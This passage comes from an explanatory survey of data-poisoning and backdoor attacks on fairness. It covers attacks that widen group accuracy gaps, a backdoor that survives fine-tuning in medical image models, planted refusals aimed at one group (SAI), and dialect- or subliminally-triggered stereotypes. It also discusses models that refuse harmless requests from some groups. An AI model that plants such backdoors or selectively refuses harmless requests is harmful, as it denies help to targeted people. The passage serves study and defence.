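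Mehrabi and colleagues tested both attacks on German credit records, COMPAS and a survey of drug use, with gender as the protected trait. The influence attack widened the gaps between men and women most. The anchoring attack was subtler and usually reduced accuracy less. An older attack designed only to reduce accuracy had much less effect on the gaps.

The amount of poisoned data ranged from a tenth of the amount of clean data to an equal amount, so between 9% and 50% of the training set was fake. Someone who runs the data collection could plausibly add that much, but an outsider probably couldn't.

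### When the victim trains for fairness

A developer can make fairness part of training by choosing the model with the lowest loss among those whose gap between groups on the training data stays below a limit. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* that this can make a model easier to poison. The limit gives a small group the same importance as a large one, so each record about the small group, poisoned or not, has more influence on the model. The gap can also widen on new cases while the model still meets the limit on its training data.

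Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, built an attack on these models with a dial, α, between two aims:

maximize α × accuracy loss + (1 − α) × γ × gap

The constant γ puts the two quantities on the same scale. The researchers added 211 poisoned records to 2,111 clean ones from COMPAS, so about 9% of the training set was poisoned. They compared Black and white defendants. The table gives their results for the attack that alters records' features, with a limit of 12 points during training. For equalized odds, they report the larger of the two error-rate gaps instead of the average.

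| Fairness rule | Aim of the attack | Accuracy | Gap on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | No attack | 95.0% | 10.8 points |
| Equalized odds | Widen the gap (α = 0) | 90.8% | 19.5 points |
| Equalized odds | Reduce accuracy (α = 1) | 82.8% | 6.3 points |
| Demographic parity | No attack | 88.7% | 17.5 points |
| Demographic parity | Widen the gap (α = 0) | 88.3% | 24.6 points |
| Demographic parity | Reduce accuracy (α = 1) | 85.3% | 18.4 points |

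Under demographic parity, the attack widened the gap by 7.1 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Under equalized odds, the attack on accuracy made the model much less accurate but narrowed the gap. The starting accuracy is inflated because Van and colleagues drew their clean and test data from the 60% of cases that were easiest for a model to classify. Real case files would include more borderline people, and it isn't clear how well the attack would work on them.

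In another version of the attack, every poisoned record was genuine and the attacker only chose which ones to add, so checking each record for errors would not reveal the attack. Tightening the limit from 12 points to 5 raised the gap from 12.6 to 18.5 points under equalized odds but lowered it from 19.5 to 9.9 under demographic parity. Whether a tighter limit makes this attack more harmful therefore depends on which fairness rule the developer picks.

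### Why overall accuracy can stay high

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, separate "target damage", the rise in errors within the chosen group, from "collateral damage", the rise among everyone else. If the group makes up a share *g* of all cases, then:

overall loss of accuracy = g × target damage + (1 − g) × collateral damage

Suppose a group makes up 3% of applicants, and an attack raises the model's error rate on that group by 50 percentage points without affecting anyone else. Overall accuracy then falls by only 1.5 points. The same increase for half of all applicants would lower it by 25 points, which would be easy to notice. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed can therefore severely harm a small group but only slightly harm a group as large as women.

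Jagielski and colleagues showed that poisoning can concentrate a classifier's errors on one group. After they added 126 mislabeled pictures to a training set of 25,000, the classifier got 74% of one cluster of similar pictures wrong but did about as well as before on the rest. In a set of 7,000 faces, 29 poisoned images raised the error rate for one subgroup by 50 percentage points. These subgroups were among the most vulnerable the researchers could find. In a test on US census data, they defined groups by race, sex and education and added one poisoned record per group member. The worst-hit group lost 46.7 percentage points of accuracy, but the ten worst-hit groups lost only 14.8 on average.

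### Which groups are easiest to harm

People often assume that the smallest groups are the most exposed, and some theory supports this. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved that in some situations an attacker can force any learning method to produce an overly biased classifier, however much data it has, and that the extra bias grows as the protected group's share of the data shrinks. This is probably because an attacker who controls 1% of all records can add one poisoned record for every two genuine ones about a group that makes up 2% of the data, but only one for every fifty about a group that makes up half.

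But the theorem describes the worst case, and experiments do not show a simple relationship with size. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) attacked thousands of groups in the census data and measured how much poison it took to make a simple linear classifier wrong about half of each group. The amount was not strongly correlated with group size. The best predictor was how much worse a model would fit the clean data if it got that group wrong. An attacker needs less poison when the classifier's boundary can move across a group without crossing many other people, because little clean data opposes the move, and more when the group is surrounded by people whom the model classifies confidently, because the poison has to outweigh all of them.

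The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs is hard to guess from a description of the group. Two groups of female clerical workers in the census data were about the same size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. They differed only in the relationship category on the form, which was "not in family" for one and "unmarried" for the other. The attack on the "not in family" group needed poisoned data equal to 7% of the clean data, while the attack on the "unmarried" group needed only 2%. The error in these experiments was to predict a high income for someone with a low one, which might help a loan applicant. The experiments measure how easily an attacker can change a group's results, regardless of which kind of error would harm the group.

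In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) found that it can be hard to poison a model against very small groups. They ran 1,626 experiments on census records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities, adding poisoned data in proportion to each group's size. Even with two wrong labels for every correct one, accuracy on the smallest groups fell by only about 4 points for the comments and 9 for the photographs. The models apparently had too few examples to learn a rule about the whole group.

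In the middle range, the damage depended heavily on the model. One group consisted of 314 harmless comments mentioning Buddhists, and the attack taught models to flag such comments as toxic. It lowered the smallest model's accuracy on the group by 2 points and a larger model's by 82. All of these models are tiny compared with current language models, so it is unclear whether the trend continues at larger sizes. Damage was greatest in the census data, where race and sex are columns in the table, and lowest in the photographs, where the model has to infer the group from the picture.

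The theory and the experiments differ partly because they set different limits on how many records the attacker can change. Producing two wrong labels for every correct one requires changing about 209 labels in the group of 314 comments, but nearly 3,700 in the largest group that Gupta and colleagues describe, which has 5,541. An attacker who can change only a few hundred records could do little to the larger group. The groups most at risk are probably small enough to poison within the attacker's limit, large enough for the model to learn something about them, and easy for the model to tell apart from everyone else.

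### Group-conditional backdoors in generative models

A generative model does the same job as a classifier when someone gives it a picture and asks it to choose a diagnosis. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, planted a backdoor in models of this kind that read both images and text. Their attacker trains the model and then publishes it for others to download, so there is no separate victim to anticipate at first, and a single loss is enough:

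loss = average over everyone of −log P(a | x)
+ average over other people of −log P(a | τ(x))
+ average over the target group of −log P(b | τ(x))

Here *x* is an image with a question, *a* is the correct answer, and *b* is a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. τ(x) is the same input with the trigger added. P is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and −log P shrinks as that probability rises, so training makes the answer in each term more likely. The first term trains the model to answer correctly for everyone when there is no trigger. The second trains it to answer correctly for people outside the target group even when the trigger is present. The third trains it to give the attacker's answer when the image contains both the trigger and a member of the target group.

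A hospital that downloads the model will probably fine-tune it, which tends to erase a backdoor. Luo and Shu therefore add three terms that act on the model's internal representation of each case, a long list of numbers computed before the answer:

- The "anchor" term keeps the representation of other people's cases the same with and without the trigger.
- The "repel" term pushes the target group's triggered cases away from their normal representation.
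- The "cluster" term pulls those triggered cases together, so that later training is more likely to shift them as a block than to scatter them.

The attacker also rehearses the victim's part by repeatedly fine-tuning the model on clean data and readjusting the trigger to what remains.

The main test used photographs of skin lesions, with women as the target group and "melanoma" as the attacker's answer. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data. These are the results for LLaVA, a freely downloadable model with 7 billion weights:

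| Stage | Trigger | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the attack | No | 83.9% | 75.6% | 8.4 points |
| After the attack | Yes | 11.3% | 60.5% | 49.2 points |
| After two rounds of clean fine-tuning | No | 96.1% | 95.5% | 0.6 points |
| After two rounds of clean fine-tuning | Yes | 62.3% | 93.2% | 30.9 points |

An earlier attack of this type, TrojFair, began with a larger gap of 64.3 points, but only 8.8 points remained after the same fine-tuning. The last two rows are alarming because a hospital that tested its finished model on ordinary images would find it accurate, with almost no gap between the sexes. The percentages are consistent with a final test set of 77 images of women and 133 of men, which would give the 30.9-point gap a margin of error of roughly 12 points.

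At first, the trigger also lowered accuracy for men by 15 points, so the attack was less selective than its loss function was designed to make it. On Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion weights), the final gap was about 16 points, but the model got only about 10% of all triggered images right, which is closer to general failure than to discrimination. On DeepSeek-VL (1.3 billion weights), the gap grew from 12 to about 70 points during clean fine-tuning. Luo and Shu also conclude that mixing old training data into the new, a common way to stop a model from forgetting, strengthens the backdoor. That conclusion is doubtful because the gaps they give for comparison, 58 to 69 points, do not match the 28 to 33 points in their main results for the same model and images.

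The attack's greatest practical limitation is that someone has to add a trigger to a woman's case before the model receives it. The trigger consists of a pattern spread over the whole image and extra text in the question. The experiments also tested only choices among fixed labels, so they do not show that the method works on written assessments of patients or job applicants.

### Existing bias as a security weakness

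An attacker may not need to poison a model. Cerreta and Costa (2026) argue in *Everyone's a little bit racist* that an attacker can exploit a bias already present in a finished model. Their attacker can only send images to the model and read its scores. A program searches by trial and error for a way to alter the images so that the model responds differently to two groups. The researchers tried this on a widely available filter for sexual images and turned it into a crude detector of ethnicity. Its scores separated Black from white faces with 73% to 86% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For age and gender, accuracy was only 64% to 66%.

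In all 12 runs for ethnicity, the search ended with the filter rating white faces as sexual after they were altered. Cerreta and Costa suspect that skewed training data is the cause but say that the results are not enough to prove it. A simpler possible explanation is that the filter reacts to brightness, which differs between skin tones, without having learned anything about ethnicity. The experiment did not lead to a decision about anyone, but it does show that a company can protect its training data perfectly and still leave an attacker a weakness to exploit.

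Existing bias can also help an attacker who uses poison. In the artificial data of Solans and colleagues, the attack widened the gap more when the two groups were already further apart. Rose and colleagues examined 4,338 census groups and found that the clean model was already wrong about at least half of the members in 1,602 of them, so an attacker needed no poison for those groups.

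## Training a model to refuse one group of people

The backdoors described above make a model give wrong answers about members of a group. A model can also treat a group worse by refusing to answer. Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, using examples of such requests paired with refusals. In August 2025, security researchers published an attack called Subversive Alignment Injection (SAI), which trains a model to also refuse harmless requests that involve a chosen group. The poisoned model still refuses dangerous requests and helps everyone else.

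In the researchers' main scenario, the attacker trains a poisoned adapter and shares it online. A company downloads it and may fine-tune it further on its own data. The model refuses whenever the question, the user's profile or a document mentions the group, so the attacker doesn't have to insert a trigger later.

### Why the model blames the group and not the question

Suppose a training example asks how a man should prepare for a job interview, and the answer is a refusal. From that example alone, the model could learn to refuse questions about men, questions about interviews or requests for advice in general. Contrasting examples tie the refusal to the group, much as clean number lists tied the German answers to the name Michael in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues.

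If the same question about a woman is paired with a helpful answer, the two examples' effects on how the model responds to the words about interviews roughly cancel out, and only the word "man" remains associated with refusal. After many such pairs on different subjects, the model tends to refuse questions about men on any subject.

Studies of ordinary safety training support this explanation. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found that models come to associate refusal with the harmless parts of harmful requests. For instance, a request for help with a fake testimonial video includes the harmless act of making a video. The researchers took a Llama 3 model whose safety training had been removed and fine-tuned it on harmful requests with refusals and about 22,000 ordinary requests with answers. The model then refused 96% of a set of grade-school math problems.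 When they replaced the ordinary requests with 248 harmless ones that closely resembled the refused ones, it refused only 1% of the problems, and refusals of general chat requests fell from 57% to 21%. However, the model also complied with harmful requests somewhat more often.

Xue and colleagues used near-copies to stop a model from refusing too much, but an attacker can use them to confine refusals to one group. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models. They similarly trained the models on matching examples without the trigger, to keep the planted behavior from spreading to other requests.

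Exact pairs may not always be necessary. The SAI researchers describe using them for two targets, men and supporters or policies of the US Democratic Party. For gamers and lawyers, they describe only refused examples, yet the resulting models were about as selective. Ordinary training requests may have provided enough contrast, since they seldom come from someone who mentions being a gamer or a lawyer.

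### Why a refusal is easy to plant

The SAI researchers argue that strengthening a model's existing tendency to refuse changes the model less than teaching it something new. If training makes an apology more likely at the start of an answer, the model completes the refusal as it learned to in safety training. To plant a new opinion, the attacker has to change what the model writes throughout the answer.

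They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities of all possible answers stay the same and grows as they shift. If the model now refuses a question with probability *p* and the attacker wants it to refuse with probability *q*, the smallest change that achieves this is:

smallest change = q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Raising the probability of refusal from 1% to 90% requires a change of about 3.8. Raising the probability of a new kind of answer from one in a million to 90% requires about 12.1. The change is larger still if the attacker cares about exactly what the new answer contains, because the model must also shift probability among many possible wordings, whereas any apology works as a refusal.

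The argument holds if refusal is initially at least as likely as the alternative. The researchers formally claim that the extra change needed to teach the model particular wording is enough by itself, but their proof does not establish this, and it is false in general. If a model almost never refuses a question but quite often gives a curt or discouraging answer, making such answers more common can require a smaller change than making it refuse. The theory explains why refusal is easier to plant than behavior the model does not already have, but it does not show that refusal is the easiest way to treat a group worse.

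To test the argument, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on the same 100 prompts in two ways, once with refusals and once with answers the model was unlikely to give. The refusals required smaller adjustments. Because the researchers chose unlikely answers for the comparison, the test does not cover the case in which the theory fails.

They also looked for the planted refusal inside the model. They compared its internal activity on 100 questions about Democrats, which it refused, with its activity on 100 questions on other topics, which it answered, and took the difference as a "refusal direction". New activity in that direction was strong for questions about Democrats and weak for others. But the two sets of questions also differed in topic, so the direction may partly represent the topic.

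Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) provide independent evidence in *BackdoorLLM*. They planted several behaviors in four models using five kinds of trigger. On average, the models gave the planted refusal more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present, and about 1% of the time or less when it was absent. Attempts to make the models write negatively succeeded only 33% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. This fits the theory, but a fixed apology is also easier to teach and count than a negative tone. The triggers were words or phrases, so the experiment did not test whether a model can learn to refuse a group of people.

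### Refusal rates and poisoning rates

SAI's main tests used four models with 7 or 13 billion weights. For each target group, the researchers asked 100 questions about that group, then the same questions about another group. To identify refusals, they searched the answers for typical apologies and had GPT-4 check that no useful information followed. The poisoned models refused 85% to 93% of questions about the target group and 1% to 4% of questions about other groups. Their scores for general helpfulness and safety stayed close to those of unpoisoned models.

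The attack needed less poisoned data when the target was narrower, such as questions about only the Democratic Party's health policy. The table shows the results for which the researchers report a poisoning rate, which is the poisoned share of the data used to train the adapter.

| Target and use | Model | Poisoning rate | Refused or rejected | Same test, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party's policy on one subject | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.2% | 73% | About 2% |
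| A party's policy on one subject | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.2% | 76% | About 3% |
| South Asian patients of a medical chatbot | Llama, 7 billion weights | 1% | 23% | Close to 0% |
| One ethnic group in nine other chat uses | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 1% | Up to 40% | Below 10% |
| Stanford graduates in résumé screening | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 1% | 27% | 2% |

Refusals increased with the poisoning rate in each of the last three tests. The models in the first two rows had a much narrower rule to learn, and the researchers tested them directly on it, whereas the last three rows come from complete applications. The higher refusal rates in the first two rows therefore do not mean that less poison works better.

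### A medical chatbot that does not answer

The medical experiment used ChatDoctor, a freely available chatbot that gives patients health advice. Patients first enter their name, sex, age and ethnicity, because some risks and normal test values differ between groups. The researchers added the poisoned adapter, then fine-tuned the model with 50 passes over 10,000 clean exchanges between doctors and patients. They asked 100 medical questions while posing as South Asian patients and the same 100 while posing as patients of other ethnicities.

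With 1% poison, the chatbot refused 23% of the South Asian patients' questions and almost none of the others. Because the sample was only 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%. But the questions were identical apart from the patient's ethnicity, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The result also shows that a planted refusal can survive realistic clean training for a particular job.

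The nine other uses were business, careers, creative writing, education, general questions, health, marketing, personal matters and technology. The chatbot again received a profile of each user. Refusals for the targeted group reached 40% at 1% poisoning, a gap of 38 points. The researchers present 38 points as the result for all nine uses in their summary but write "up to" in their fuller account, so the figure should not be read as an average. The attack was less effective on 100 prompts that GPT-4 wrote for the test than on the original prompts.

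### How a missing summary becomes a rejection

In the résumé test, the model first summarized a résumé in light of the employer's criteria, then decided whether the candidate was suitable.

A hypothetical applicant has a Stanford degree and six years of experience managing databases, which the employer requires. A clean model includes both in its summary. In the second step, it compares the summary with the job description, finds the required experience and recommends the applicant. In the poisoned model, the word "Stanford" triggers an apology with no details about the applicant in place of the summary. The second step still works as intended, but it finds no database experience in that text and rejects the applicant because it treats missing information as a lack of qualifications.

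The researchers ran 100 résumés of suitable Stanford graduates through this process, then replaced Stanford with other universities and ran them again. With 1% poison, the tool rejected 27% of the Stanford résumés and 2% of the altered ones. The researchers report a demographic parity difference of about 27 points, but the gap between these two rates is 25. With 100 résumés in each set, the true gap is probably between 16 and 34 points.

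Every candidate in this test was suitable, so the 25-point gap between the two groups is an equal opportunity difference. The selection rates were 73% and 98%, an impact ratio of 0.74. If an employer's clean tool selected 20% of all applicants, and the same refusals affected good and bad résumés equally, the impact ratio would be unchanged but the gap would be only about 5 points.

This model was easier to poison than the medical chatbot. The researchers mixed the poison into the roughly 5,000 examples that taught it to screen résumés, so 1% was only about 50 examples, and no clean training followed. However, the poisoning worked less well on summaries. At the same poisoning rate, the model refused direct questions about 1.5 times as often.

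The dataset's creators had anonymized the résumés but left in the names of universities, so removing applicants' names would not have stopped the attack. Stanford graduates are not a protected group, but the name of a women's college or a historically Black university would reveal many applicants' sex or race just as easily.

### What survives later training

The researchers tested whether clean fine-tuning removes the planted refusals by training a poisoned model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 examples about cricket, repeated 150 times. The model still refused 26% of questions about Democrats, 27% about men, 19% from gamers and 20% from lawyers. In the main tests on the same model, those rates were 88% to 93%. If the starting rates were similar here, the training removed roughly 70% to 80% of the refusals.

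Cricket questions are a weak test, because hardly any would contradict a rule about Democrats or lawyers. The findings of Xue and colleagues suggest that answered questions about the targeted group would work better, even with far fewer examples. An owner who doesn't know the target could include such questions about every protected group, but nobody has shown that this removes SAI.

The researchers also tried the attack on federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without sharing their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends the changes in the weights to a server, which averages them. In a simulation with ten participants, one malicious participant that poisoned its data caused the shared model to refuse an average of 59% of questions about the four targets, or 66% when it also altered its training objective. Two malicious participants who only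 poisoned their data raised refusals about Democrats to 95%, though the model also refused 13% of questions about other parties. The other participants never see the poisoned records, which gives an attacker an advantage. Detectors built for other kinds of poisoning also largely missed SAI.

### Old models and unusual targets

Most of the targets were not groups that usually face discrimination. The South Asian patients are the clearest exception. Laws against sex discrimination protect men, but gamers, lawyers and Stanford graduates have no comparable protection, and political affiliation is protected only in some places. Testing a harmless target is a reasonable way to show that an attack works, and the method does not depend on the target being privileged, but the results may not hold for every group.

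In these tests, the text usually identified the group directly, through a word in the question, a field in a profile or the name of one university. Real applicants rarely state their ethnicity or religion, so a model would have to infer them from names, languages or memberships. In the PoisonForge experiments described earlier, a planted behavior spread poorly from one person's name to others. An attack on women or Muslims in general might therefore need more poisoned data than an attack on graduates of one school, or it might miss many of its targets.

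The models are also old and small. Most date from 2023, the newest, Llama 3.1, is from 2024, and the largest has 13 billion weights. Current commercial models are far more capable and go through more elaborate safety training. These differences could make refusals more precise and harder to misdirect, or they could create a stronger tendency to refuse that an attacker could exploit.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication on newer models. The experiments by Li and colleagues come closest, but they used inserted triggers and models of the same generation. Hughes and colleagues tested a large collection of attacks on models of up to 70 billion weights. One attack uses a person as the trigger and makes the model write negatively whenever a certain celebrity comes up. Others remove refusals, change the tone of answers or make models label dangerous requests as safe.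 None is designed to cause refusals, so the collection does not test SAI.

### Refusals that nobody planted

Unpoisoned models also refuse some groups more than others. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 freely downloadable models. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, one of the models in the SAI experiments, refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to a user who expressed pride in being Jewish.

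Safety training probably accounts for much of this, since it often includes hateful requests about these groups. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tested three models with requests for harmful content about 41 groups, changing only the group named in each request. Among religious groups, all three models refused most often for Jews and Muslims and least often for Taoists. These refusals protect the group, because the user wants to attack it. The same caution becomes a problem when models also refuse harmless questions.

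A user's own identity can also affect whether a chatbot refuses a request. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) describes tests in which simulated users gave their age, gender and ethnicity before making political requests or asking for censored information. The chatbot refused self-identified Asian American users more often than users of other races. This is closer to how ChatDoctor refused South Asian patients, although those patients asked ordinary medical questions and an attack caused the refusals.

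Inherited differences like these would help an attacker avoid detection. If a model already refuses one in six harmless prompts about a group, its owner may attribute a few more refusals to excessive caution. Such groups may also be easier to attack, because under the SAI researchers' formula, raising refusals from 16% to 90% requires a change of about 1.3, compared with 3.8 when the starting rate is 1%. Some religious and ethnic minorities would then be at greater risk than the targets in most of the experiments, but nobody has tested this.

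### Who would notice

Patients notice a refusal more easily than a slightly worse answer. But the refusal looks like the safety messages that chatbots give everyone, and patients can't see that someone else got an answer to the same question. Changing the ethnicity in the profile and asking again would expose the attack, though few patients would have a reason to try.

The clinic is in a better position to notice the refusals if it keeps records. It would still have to sort them by group, because if South Asians make up 5% of patients, refusing 23% of their questions raises the overall refusal rate by only about 1.2 points. A clinic with mostly South Asian patients would probably notice within days.

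In the hiring case, the rejected applicant never sees the summary, and the recruiter may see only the final recommendation. The summary would contain an apology instead of the applicant's experience. An employer could easily catch this version of the attack by searching all the summaries for such apologies and having a person review those résumés. The search would not catch a model that wrote a vague summary and left out the applicant's best qualifications. Detection also depends on the target, since recruiters would probably wonder why no one from Stanford was getting through but might not notice the absence of graduates of a small women's college.

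One case suggests that selective refusal can go unreported for months, even in a widely used model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. The American security company gave the model the same programming tasks while changing the organization that the code was for. The model refused 45% of the time when the code was for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes worked out a detailed plan for the code before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the behavior was in the weights. The company could not establish the cause, but suggested that DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply with Chinese rules on AI content. There is no evidence of an outside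 attacker. CrowdStrike sent the model 30,250 prompts and published the finding ten months after the model's release.

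## Fine-tuning that teaches stereotypes

Fine-tuning can teach a model to apply stereotypes, such as treating members of a group as criminal, lazy or unfit to lead, as well as to refuse to help people. Researchers have planted stereotypes in models by pairing a dialect with insulting replies and by training a model on harmless-looking text written by a biased model. Others have studied what a company could do by deliberately biasing its own model.

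### A dialect as the trigger

African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, used it as a trigger, which its speakers would set off unknowingly. The dialect shows in grammar and word choice throughout a message, so a filter cannot catch it by looking for a single suspicious word. *Poison with Style* describes a similar attack on programming models. Its trigger is a way of formatting code, and the poisoned models write code with security flaws 95% of the time.

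Abbas and colleagues started from Dolly-15k, a public set of 15,000 instructions with answers. They had GPT-4o write prompts in AAVE with toxic replies, each expressing one of ten common stereotypes about African Americans. They mixed between 4 and 200 of these pairs into the clean examples and trained adapters for four models. They then gave each model the same prompts in AAVE and in Standard American English, and scored the answers with Detoxify, which rates how toxic a text is.

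The table shows the scores from the first version of the paper, published in July 2025. They appear to be averages on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell lists the score for AAVE first, then the score for standard English.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Llama (1 billion weights) | Llama (3 billion) | Qwen (1.5 billion) | Mistral (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 5.3 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 0.4 |
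| 4 (0.1%) | 3,800 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 1.7 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 5.5 / 1.1 |
| 40 (1%) | 3,960 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 3.4 / 1.2 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 10.8 / 9.5 |
| 200 (5%) | 3,996 | 23.8 / 11.5 | 35.1 / 4.5 | 2.5 / 2.1 | 14.5 / 4.9 |
| 50 (0.33%) | 15,000 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 16.6 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 10.1 / 4.3 |
| 100 (0.66%) | 15,000 | 4.4 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 1.2 | 12.2 / 6.3 |
| 200 (1.31%) | 15,000 | 66.1 / 7.4 | 2.4 / 1.8 | 24.1 / 1.9 | 20.0 / 0.5 |

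The attack evidently has an effect. With 200 poisoned examples, the AAVE score was higher than the clean model's in seven of eight cases, sometimes much higher. The poisoned models also scored higher for AAVE than for standard English in 21 of 24 tests, but so did all four clean models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that even unpoisoned models attribute different traits to people who write in the dialect.

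But the scores do not rise steadily with the amount of poison. The clean Llama with 3 billion weights scored 5.3 on AAVE prompts, higher than four of its six poisoned versions, including the one with 0.1% poison. When the researchers kept the 200 poisoned examples and raised the number of clean ones from about 4,000 to 15,000, the smaller Llama's score rose from 23.8 to 66.1, while the larger one's fell from 35.1 to 2.4.

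This may be because the test was small. In a separate audit of Qwen and Mistral for stereotypes, all the percentages are even numbers, which suggests about 50 answers per model. If the toxicity averages also come from 50 answers, a single extremely toxic answer adds two points, and two or three such answers could account for the clean model's 5.3. Abbas and colleagues give no margins of error, so the individual numbers don't support a claim about how much poison an attacker needs.

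In the first version, Abbas and colleagues also claimed that larger models amplify the effect, but the table does not support this. At three of the six poisoning rates, the larger Llama scored lower on AAVE prompts than the smaller one, and at four, its score rose less from its clean baseline than the smaller model's did. The claim no longer appears in the abstract of the October 2025 revision. In that revision, they add a Southern dialect, report that the effect is most consistent for AAVE, and describe standard English as less affected "yet not immune". This description fits the table better, since the smaller Llama's score for standard English rose from 0.3 to 11.5.

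### The stereotype audit

Toxicity scores miss prejudice that is politely worded, so Abbas and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each answer to an AAVE prompt reflected any of the ten stereotypes, and how biased it was on a scale from 1 to 5. The worst result was for the larger Llama with 5% poison, where GPT-4o found stereotypes in 72% of answers and gave an average bias rating of 3.6. The share of answers with stereotypes was 34% to 50% for Mistral and 32% to 42% for Qwen.

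Qwen's results are hard to interpret. GPT-4o found stereotypes in 34% of its answers after fine-tuning on four poisoned examples and 3,800 clean ones, and in 38% or 42% after fine-tuning on 200 poisoned examples, depending on the amount of clean data. Either four examples had nearly the full effect, which would be surprising, or GPT-4o finds stereotypes in about a third of this model's answers even without poisoning. The unpoisoned model's share would show which explanation is right, but the results for Qwen and Mistral do not include it. They also cover only AAVE prompts, so they cannot show that standard English fared better. Qwen also sometimes answered in Chinese, which lowered its toxicity scores.

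Abbas and colleagues also found that their poisoned models produced racial slurs when asked for racist content, often at the first attempt, while the clean models refused. Because the poison contained no slurs, the researchers conclude that it weakened the models' safeguards and released prejudice learned in pretraining. They may be right, but they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data alone weakened safeguards. A fair comparison would therefore need a model fine-tuned on the same clean examples, and it is unclear whether the models that refused had been.

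*Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* (2025), a blog post, describes a smaller experiment with a cleaner design. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights was trained on about 7,000 medical questions, half in AAVE with bad advice as the answer and half in standard English with good advice. Before training, the model answered test prompts in the two dialects about equally well. Afterwards, GPT-4o rated its answer to the AAVE version of every test prompt as worse than its answer to the standard English version. The good answers to standard English questions provide the kind of contrast that limited planted refusals to one group in the SAI experiments. However, the attacker has to control half of the fine-tuning set, and the test covered only a few prompts.

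The same post suggests that a dialect gap can arise unintentionally. A version of the model that had learned bad medical advice only from questions in standard English behaved somewhat better on most of the AAVE prompts. A company whose bad examples happened to come mainly from one group of customers might produce a gap in the same way.

### Subliminal learning and emergent misalignment

An attacker may be able to teach a model stereotypes about a group without writing anything about that group. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted stereotypes using stories and computer code that never mention the targeted group. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, because it is cheap and looks cleaner than web text. Anyone who supplies such text could try this attack.

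The attack combines two earlier discoveries. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. A "teacher" model that prefers owls can pass this preference to a "student" model through lists of numbers. Clarke and colleagues' use of number lists to make a model answer in German is another example. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful material makes it behave badly in general. A model that learns to give reckless advice on one subject may become more likely to produce harmful content on others.

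Cho and colleagues first fine-tuned the teacher on about 6,000 examples of subtly dangerous advice about extreme sports. This cut its average refusal rate on the later writing requests from 8.9% to 0.6%. They then gave the teacher a hidden instruction stating a stereotype as fact, such as that Muslims are dangerous, and had it write stories or code on ordinary subjects.

Next, they deleted every text that mentioned the group, by searching for keywords and then having another model look for indirect references. This removed between a tenth and a half of the stories. The remaining texts included an outline for a zombie thriller and a function that converts text to capitals. Finally, they fine-tuned a student model, without the hidden instruction, on up to 3,700 of the remaining stories or on a larger set of code.

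To explain why the bias might survive the filter, Cho and colleagues rely on an approximation from earlier work:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(p, r)

P is the probability that the model gives answer *r* to request *p* under hidden instruction *s*. ψ(s) is a list of numbers that depends only on the instruction, and φ(p, r) is a list of the same length that depends only on the request and the answer. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. The instruction therefore makes some answers slightly more likely even when they have nothing to do with the instruction's subject.

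The instruction can't be inferred from one zombie story, but several thousand stories written under it are all shifted slightly in the same direction, and training makes the student more likely to write such stories. Roughly speaking, the student can do this by behaving as if the instruction were present. Since ψ(s) is the same for every request, the student then also behaves that way when someone asks about Muslims.

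### How far the BBQ scores rose

The researchers measured the result on BBQ's unsettled stories. This table shows the largest rise in bias score, in points, at any stage of training that they checked:

| Planted stereotype | Llama, stories | Mistral, stories | OLMo, stories | Llama, code | Mistral, code | OLMo, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims as dangerous | 46.3 | 35.4 | 26.8 | 17.1 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
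| Poor people as lazy | 21.9 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 17.0 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Black people as athletic, not intelligent | 16.6 | 14.5 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
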